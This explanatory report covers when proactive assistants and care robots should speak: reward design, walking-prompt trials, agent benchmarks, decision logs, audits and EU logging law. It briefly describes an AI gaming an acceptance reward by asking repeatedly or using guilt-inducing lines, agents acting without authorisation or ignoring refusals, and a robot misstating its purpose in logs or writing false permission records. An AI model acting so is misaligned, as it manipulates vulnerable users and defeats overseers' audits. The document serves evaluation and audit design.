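| Reward used in training | Speaks above | Approaches | Needs met | False alarms | Full score |
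|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 28% | 100 | 51 | 49 | −582 |
| No interruption term | 17% | 200 | 71 | 129 | −722 |
| No false-alarm term | 13% | 300 | 86 | 214 | −952 |
| No missed-need term | 63% | 40 | 30 | 10 | −660 |
| Needs met only | 0% | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | −4,200 |

Without the false-alarm term, the robot makes three times as many approaches, and without the missed-need term, it ignores 70 of her 100 needs. A robot rewarded only for meeting needs speaks at every opportunity, as Kim and colleagues' assistant did before training, and scores far below the −1,000 it would get by never speaking.

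### Why acceptance is a poor teacher

A company can't observe most of that table, because its records show only how often the robot spoke and how often the woman said yes. Suppose she says yes exactly when she needs help. If the company rewards the number of acceptances, the robot scores highest by speaking all 1,000 times. If it rewards the acceptance rate, the policy with 40 approaches scores highest in the table, because 75% of them succeed. The records would not show the 70 needs that policy missed. Neither reward leads to the policy with 100 approaches.

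Lu and colleagues avoided this problem because their annotators also judged the moments when silence was right, but nobody does that for a product in someone's home. Fu and colleagues partly correct for the gap by giving more weight to responses from situations in which the system rarely speaks. Weighting can't help with situations in which the system never speaks, because there are no responses to weight.

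Acceptance also depends on how the system asks. Suppose the woman has a 30% chance of agreeing each time the robot offers a chat. If it asks three times and her answers are independent, there is a 66% chance that she agrees at least once, although she wants a chat no more than before. A model trained on acceptance can therefore improve its score by asking repeatedly, or by using the guilt-inducing lines that keep people talking to companion apps, without getting better at recognising needs. Counting each refusal as a loss would weaken that incentive, but a developer would still need to know whether the chat did her any good.

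### HeartSteps and micro-randomised trials

HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk, measures the effect of its prompts with a micro-randomised trial. In this kind of trial, software randomly chooses whether to send a person a prompt, and repeats that choice many times for each person.

The first trial had 37 adults and lasted 42 days, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, which reanalyses its data. Each participant chose up to five decision points a day, about two and a half hours apart. At each one, the app first checked whether the person was available, and it sent nothing if the sensors showed that they were already walking. Otherwise, it chose at random whether to send a suggestion to be active. This allowed up to 210 small experiments per person.

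A wearable tracker measures a short-term outcome, such as the number of steps in the next half hour. Suppose people take an average of 300 steps after a prompt and 260 without one. Because chance determined which moments had a prompt, the difference of 40 steps is an estimate of the prompt's effect. Researchers can make the same comparison for mornings and evenings, or for the first week and the last, to find out when prompts work and whether their effect fades.

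The tracker counts steps whether or not the app has sent anything, so sending nothing produces as much evidence as sending a message. The step counts also don't depend on people responding. Ten of the 37 participants never interacted with the app, so a record of taps would contain nothing about them.

An app can use these estimates to improve while it runs, which is known as online learning. If lunchtime prompts add 80 steps and evening prompts add none, the app might raise the chance of a lunchtime prompt from 50% to 80% and lower the chance of an evening prompt to 20%. It should still send some evening prompts, even though they will probably fail, because the person might take up evening walks and the app would otherwise never find out.

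A half-hour step count doesn't show whether someone is getting tired of the app, but a longer trial can help with that. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* sets out the plan for HeartSteps II, which began with a week of measurement without prompts and then randomised prompts for a year.

### Why an open-ended assistant has no step count

Step count is a good outcome to use because a device can measure it within minutes without asking the person anything, and because the app's purpose is to get people to walk more. General-purpose assistants have no such outcome, as An pointed out, so reinforcement learning has no validated reward to optimize.

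Some initiatives are harder to evaluate than others. In a single day, the robot in the woman's flat might remind her to take a tablet, warn her that two appointments clash, and ask how she slept. An empty compartment in the tablet box suggests that the reminder worked, and a kept appointment suggests the same for the warning. The robot gets no similar evidence about whether she welcomed the question about her sleep. It could ask her, but that would be another interruption, and it would also have to ask on days when it had said nothing.

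Developers can still train the parts of a robot's behavior that have their own measurable outcomes. But if a robot both makes conversation and reminds people to take their tablets, developers can't measure how many pleasant conversations are worth one missed tablet. Someone has to choose how to weigh the two, as Kraus and colleagues did when they gave trust more weight than speed.

### Learning about one person with dementia

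Randomising the robot's response to emergencies would be wrong, and it would produce too little data to learn from. If emergencies happen on two nights in a hundred, there are about seven a year. Tossing a coin to decide whether to respond would leave the woman without help in three or four of them.

The robot could randomise harmless choices, such as whether to suggest tea at half past three or at four, but even then it would learn slowly. If she drank her tea after 50% of the earlier reminders and 70% of the later ones, the robot would need about 180 days, at one reminder a day, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By then her dementia may have progressed, and the result may no longer hold.

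It would therefore have to start from what had worked for other people with dementia and adjust as it learned about her. Data from the existing trials would be a poor starting point. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* describes the participants in HeartSteps II as overweight but otherwise healthy, so they could presumably remember a prompt long enough to act on it.

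Measuring the outcome also needs care. She may say "yes, lovely" out of politeness and leave the tea to go cold, so an empty cup is better evidence than her answer. If she turns away or becomes upset, that should count against the approach even if she drinks the tea. Otherwise the robot may learn to use whichever tone of voice wears her down. A safer design would let it choose only among times and wordings that she, or someone who knows her well, has approved.

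Varying her reminders at random is also an experiment on her, so she should consent to it while she is still able to. Someone should check what the robot has learned before it changes its behaviour. For example, if she agrees most often late at night, a carer may recognise that she is most confused then.

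## How can a system's initiative be tested and audited?

Before release, developers can use simulations to learn some of how a model trained to take initiative behaves. Simulations can't show what happens in a real home, so someone also has to check the system after release.

### A simulated week with an agent

Proactivity-Gym, a testbed by Oh and colleagues, has ten scenarios that each cover seven to ten days. Messages and price changes arrive as a simulated clock advances, and the agent's earlier actions affect later events. In one scenario, a user called Jordan asks whether a monitor really costs £150. A good agent works out that Jordan also needs a £10 cable, prepares the purchase and returns on Tuesday to check the stock.

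Each scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how much they want the agent to do without asking. In the shopping scenario, the "Reviewer" must approve everything, even saving the plan to a shared collection. The "Planner" lets the agent save the plan but not buy anything, and the "Operator" also lets it spend the £160. Ordering the monitor without asking is therefore right only for the Operator.

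The researchers ran each of their 23 combinations of model and harness 90 times, and scored useful work, timing and depth separately. The depth score is the share of tasks on which the agent went exactly as far as the user wanted. These are averages across harnesses for the five strongest models:

| Model | Useful work (0–100) | Timing | Preferred depth | Trust, rated by AI judges (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
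| Claude Opus 5 | 65.1 | 51.7% | 52.4% | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0 | 16.7% | 50.5% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7 | 17.8% | 51.4% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.6 | 10.8% | 46.8% | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 43.9 | 6.3% | 47.0% | 3.5 |

Every model except Opus 5 averaged below 20% on timing, but the harness made a large difference. Opus 5 scored 41% with Claude Code and 62% with OpenClaw, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 26% with OpenClaw. A developer should therefore test the whole product it plans to release. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning. Turning it up to the maximum raised GPT-5.6 Sol's timing score with the Codex harness from 10% to 17%, so more reasoning solves only a small part of the problem.

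Each scenario tests timing at one moment when two tasks compete, and the agent gets credit only if it chooses the urgent task and explicitly postpones the other. On Tuesday morning, for example, Jordan has 20 minutes on the phone, enough to review the purchase or discuss the warranty but not both. Orders close at noon and the warranty can wait, so the agent should deal with the purchase and say it is putting the warranty off. Across all combinations, agents chose the urgent task 44% of the time but explicitly postponed the other only 11% of the time. Many therefore failed because they didn't explicitly postpone the second task, which matters for an office agent keeping track of tasks but much less for a kitchen robot. The score also covers only ten different decisions, however often the agents repeated them.

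The depth score has a different weakness because it counts doing too little and doing too much as equal errors. In 77% of cases where users had told agents to go ahead alone, the agents made no valid attempt to do so. That is annoying, but most people the researchers surveyed minded an unnecessary question less than an unauthorised action.

### Why AI judges overrated trust

Two language models rated how much a user would trust each agent, based on the user's wishes and the conversation so far. Their ratings correlated much more strongly with the quality of the work (0.70) than with whether the agent had respected the user's preferred depth (0.23). Opus 5 scored 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for competence, although it went to the wrong depth on nearly half of its tasks. By contrast, the 30 people in the companion study lost trust sharply after a single overstep.

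One likely reason is that the questionnaire asked the judges to rate five qualities, including competence and reliability, and an agent can do excellent work while ignoring an instruction to ask first. The judges also bore none of the consequences, whereas the human participants had to imagine being the user whose instruction the agent had ignored. But the humans and the judges rated different logs, so the study can't show exactly how inaccurate the judges were.

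The judges also disagreed with each other. One found that agents had addressed the urgent task in 31% of runs, and the other found that they had in 57%. But they ranked the combinations in nearly the same order, so the rankings are more reliable than the percentages.

AI judges can be useful alongside fixed rules. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores for 26 runs of a phone agent with ratings from four human experts. Scores that combined fixed rules with a language model's judgment were closer to the experts' ratings than scores from rules alone. But software can check with certainty whether an agent placed an order after the user said no, so that check doesn't need a language model.

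### Acting, staying silent and stopping

KnowU-Bench scores three behaviours separately: acting when the user's routine calls for it, staying silent when it doesn't, and stopping after a refusal. One large Qwen model would have looked good on a safety score alone, since it stopped after 75% of refusals and stayed silent in 74% of the cases where it should have. But it acted in only 32% of the cases that called for action.

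Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score for acting (71%). Of its 20 failures on the tasks that required initiative, 12 were unwarranted interventions and 4 were missed chances to help. The agents in Proactivity-Gym, by contrast, mostly held back after a user had delegated a task. Making an agent more cautious across the board might therefore reduce unwarranted interventions but cause it to miss more chances to help.

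A test also has to count the questions an agent asks. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) gives agents errands such as booking a flight, and its simulated users answer every question fully. An agent that asks before every step could therefore succeed at every errand while interrupting the user several times during each one.

### PITCH and the right moment in a group chat

An agent could do poorly on most of these tests either because it chose a bad moment or because it had nothing useful to say. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes with a benchmark called PITCH, which fixes the message and has the model decide only when to send it.

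The researchers had 89 people chat by text in groups of two to four to plan a trip or event or to discuss research. Afterwards, participants wrote factual messages that an assistant could usefully have contributed, such as a train fare. Each member of the group then marked the best point in the conversation for each message and the range of points where it would have been acceptable, or said that it should not appear. This produced 1,091 judgements on 384 messages from 35 conversations.

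All the participants chose the same best moment for only 30% of messages, but 77% of messages had at least one moment that everyone accepted. PITCH therefore counts a placement as correct if it matches any participant's choice.

The researchers tested 15 models in 28 configurations. In the live version, the model read the chat one turn at a time and could not take back a message it had sent.

| Who chose the moment | Matched someone's best point | Within someone's acceptable range |
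|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, seeing the whole chat | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| People outside the group, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

With hindsight, models could nearly always find an acceptable moment to speak. In real time, they spoke before anyone's acceptable range had begun 46% of the time, and after every range had ended only 1% of the time. Outsiders also spoke too early, but less often (40%).

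Part of the reason is that the chance of a mistake grows with each turn. If a model wrongly decides to speak on 5% of turns, there is a 72% chance that it has already spoken after 25 turns, about halfway through a typical chat in the study. The models' written reasoning points to another cause. In 93% of cases, a model justified speaking only by arguing that the message was relevant at that point, and in 0.14% it considered waiting. Wang and colleagues asked the models whether to insert the message now, and didn't test whether a reminder that a better moment might come would have helped.

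Although the averages don't show it, the best configuration, which used Gemini 3.6 Flash, matched someone's best point 32.8% of the time, well above the rate for human outsiders. So the benchmark doesn't show that people are better at this than every model. It also compares live decisions with judgements that participants made after reading the whole chat, which is a demanding standard for both people and models. Because the chats had already happened, nobody could observe whether a message would have improved them.

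Scoring a placement only as inside or outside a range also loses some detail. *FLUID* gives more credit for help that arrives at a better point in its window, and none for help that arrives outside the window or not at all.

### Logging the decision to stay silent

None of these tests can show how a robot will treat a particular woman over two years. To learn that, an auditor needs records of what the robot did in her home and when it did nothing. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an agent that deliberately holds back looks the same from outside as one that has crashed.

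A decision log can tell them apart. For each decision, it could hold entries like these:

| Entry | 3:04 a.m. | 3:06 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Stay silent | Ask if she is looking for something |
| Evidence | Still by the sink for two minutes | Same cupboard opened three times |
| Estimated chance of a need | 6% | 23% |
| Threshold for asking | 15% | 15% |
| Purpose | Her safety at night | Her safety at night |
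| Permission | Night-time questions, settings of 1 March | Night-time questions, settings of 1 March |
| What happened next | She stayed in the kitchen | She said she wanted a glass |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends that developers log the plans an agent rejected and let users inspect what it did for them. However, the purpose recorded in the log may be inaccurate. If the company scores the robot by how long she talks, the log may still give the purpose as "her safety at night". An auditor should therefore also see what the company rewarded during training.

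A robot that decides every second whether to approach someone can't keep a full record of each decision. It could log every approach, every silence when it estimated the chance of a need at above, say, 3%, and a random sample of the other silences. The sample matters because the robot may have been confident that no one needed help when someone did.

Suppose a group of robots stayed silent at 10,000 moments in a month. A reviewer checks 200 of those moments at random and finds four in which somebody needed help. The best estimate is that the robots missed about 200 moments when help was needed, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50 to 500. This estimate is imprecise, but much more informative than a count of complaints.

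### Claims that records can settle

A company may state that its robot never contacts relatives without permission. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a claim until the company specifies the policy, the actions and dates covered, the records that would settle the claim, and who writes those records. A checkable version might be that every call the robot made to a relative in March was permitted by the woman's settings of 1 March.

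A single unauthorised call would contradict that claim. To support it, the auditor must know that the records include every call. Digital signatures can show that nobody altered an entry, but not that the robot logged every call. Zhao therefore requires a record that the agent doesn't write, which here could be the phone company's list of calls. The robot shouldn't be able to write the record of permissions either, or it could log an approval that she never gave.

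It is harder to check whether a robot failed to call when it should have, because phone company records list only the calls it made. Evidence of missed needs has to come from other sources, such as a carer's notes or a hospital's record of a fall.

### What to count

An audit should report false alarms as a number per person per day, not only as a share of approaches. If half of a robot's approaches are false alarms, that could mean one a day or forty. The audit should also count missed needs, using the reviewed sample and outside records, and ignored refusals. A refusal is ignored when the system raises the same matter again, unless the person had agreed to another attempt.

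Audits should report figures for people with cognitive impairment separately. Suppose a robot ignores 2% of refusals from users without impairment and 20% from users with it, and one refusal in ten comes from the second group. The overall rate is 3.8%, which looks tolerable but hides the much higher rate among users with impairment. The true gap may be wider, because the robot won't log a refusal it fails to recognise, such as a turned shoulder. A person should therefore observe some of these interactions, with consent, and count the refusals independently.

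There is a hint of the same problem in simulated tests. KnowU-Bench has four kinds of user, and models scored lowest on average with the "grandma". Seed 2.0 Pro, for example, scored 71% with the researcher and 49% with the grandma. A language model played all four users, so the scores can't be used to estimate how real older people would fare, but they are a reason to measure results for real older people separately.

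### Withholding some messages at random

An auditor can't tell from even a complete log whether the system's unprompted messages helped, because people would often have managed without them. To find out, the auditor can have the system withhold some low-stakes messages at random and compare the outcomes with and without them, as in the micro-randomised trials of walking prompts.

Suppose that a robot identifies 1,000 moments for a minor reminder, such as taking an umbrella or bringing a letter to an appointment. It sends the reminder at 800 of them and withholds it at 200, chosen at random. People's needs are met (they have the umbrella or the letter) at 60% of the moments with a reminder and 50% of those without. The effect of the reminders is the difference:

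60% − 50% = 10 percentage points

Reporting only the 60% would overstate how much the robot helped. Of the 480 needs that were met, about 400 would have been met anyway, so the reminders made the difference about 80 times. If people had remembered the umbrella 60% of the time without being told, the reminders would have achieved nothing.

Chance could account for some of the gap. If the moments are independent, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is:

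√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 800 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 points

The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 2 to 18 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Withholding half of the reminders would narrow the interval to about 4 to 16 points but leave 500 reminders unsent.

The moments are probably not independent, because many come from the same person. Suppose the 1,000 moments come from 20 people, and reminders help some of them a lot and put others off. If the effect typically differs from person to person by about 20 points, the interval widens to roughly −2 to 22, and the auditor can no longer rule out that the reminders do nothing on average. The auditor would learn little about anyone else from fifty more moments with the same woman. A reminder can also affect later moments, for instance if she then leaves the umbrella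 by the door for the rest of the week.

Auditors must measure the outcome the same way whether or not the robot spoke, and people should agree to the experiment beforehand. As in training, the experiment must never include safety alerts, because withholding one could leave somebody without help in an emergency. Auditors can instead test alerts by having actors stage falls, replaying recordings, and reviewing every real emergency.

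### Who could audit, and what the law requires

The company's own staff have the easiest access to the logs but also the strongest reason to hope for a good result. An outside auditor has less at stake but depends on what the company hands over. Large buyers may be in the best position to insist on access and testing. New York's Office for the Aging, for example, could require access to logs and a trial of withheld messages as a condition of its next order of robots. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that nobody should call a result "verified" without naming who checked it, what evidence they used and how independent they were of the system.

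Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and to monitor the system once it is on the market. A law published in July 2026 delayed this requirement, according to the law firm Cooley. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A robot that only chats and gives everyday reminders may fall outside both annexes, but one that reads emotions from people's faces probably falls under Annex III.

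Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't specifically require a system to log its decisions to stay silent. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and errors also miss failures between people and systems, such as confusion over what someone has delegated.

Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that a European one, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. Under the European draft, companies would choose which events to log through their own risk management, according to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*. A company would then have reason to log the times its system stayed silent if it listed missed needs among its risks, but not if it considered only false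 alarms.

### An audit log is also a diary

A log detailed enough to reveal missed needs also records when the woman gets up, how often she seems confused and what she refuses. The Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but other law, particularly on data protection, may provide otherwise.

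*When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests that auditors should see policy versions and overrides, while someone affected by an action should see only that action, the reason given for it and how to seek a remedy. If the robot rings a neighbour, the neighbour could learn why without seeing records of the woman's other nights. Her daughter should not have an auditor's access simply because she is family.

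The robot could keep the detailed log in the flat and send the company only daily counts. It could also regularly send an outside body a digital fingerprint of the log, so that later tampering can be detected. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry but doesn't reveal what the entries say.

Video is the hardest part. If the robot deletes it at once, no auditor can check whether "standing still by the sink" was accurate or she was holding on to the sink to stay upright. A reasonable compromise is to keep a small random sample of clips, with her agreement, and delete each one soon after a reviewer has checked it. The auditor would miss some errors, but she would not have to live under permanent recording.

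She should also be able to change what the robot may sense. *Perceive Before Reasoning* recommends that users be able to inspect and change those permissions at any time, set a daily limit on interventions, and turn initiative off while still being able to ask for help. If she turns off the kitchen camera, the audit should record the gap and not count those nights as free of missed needs.
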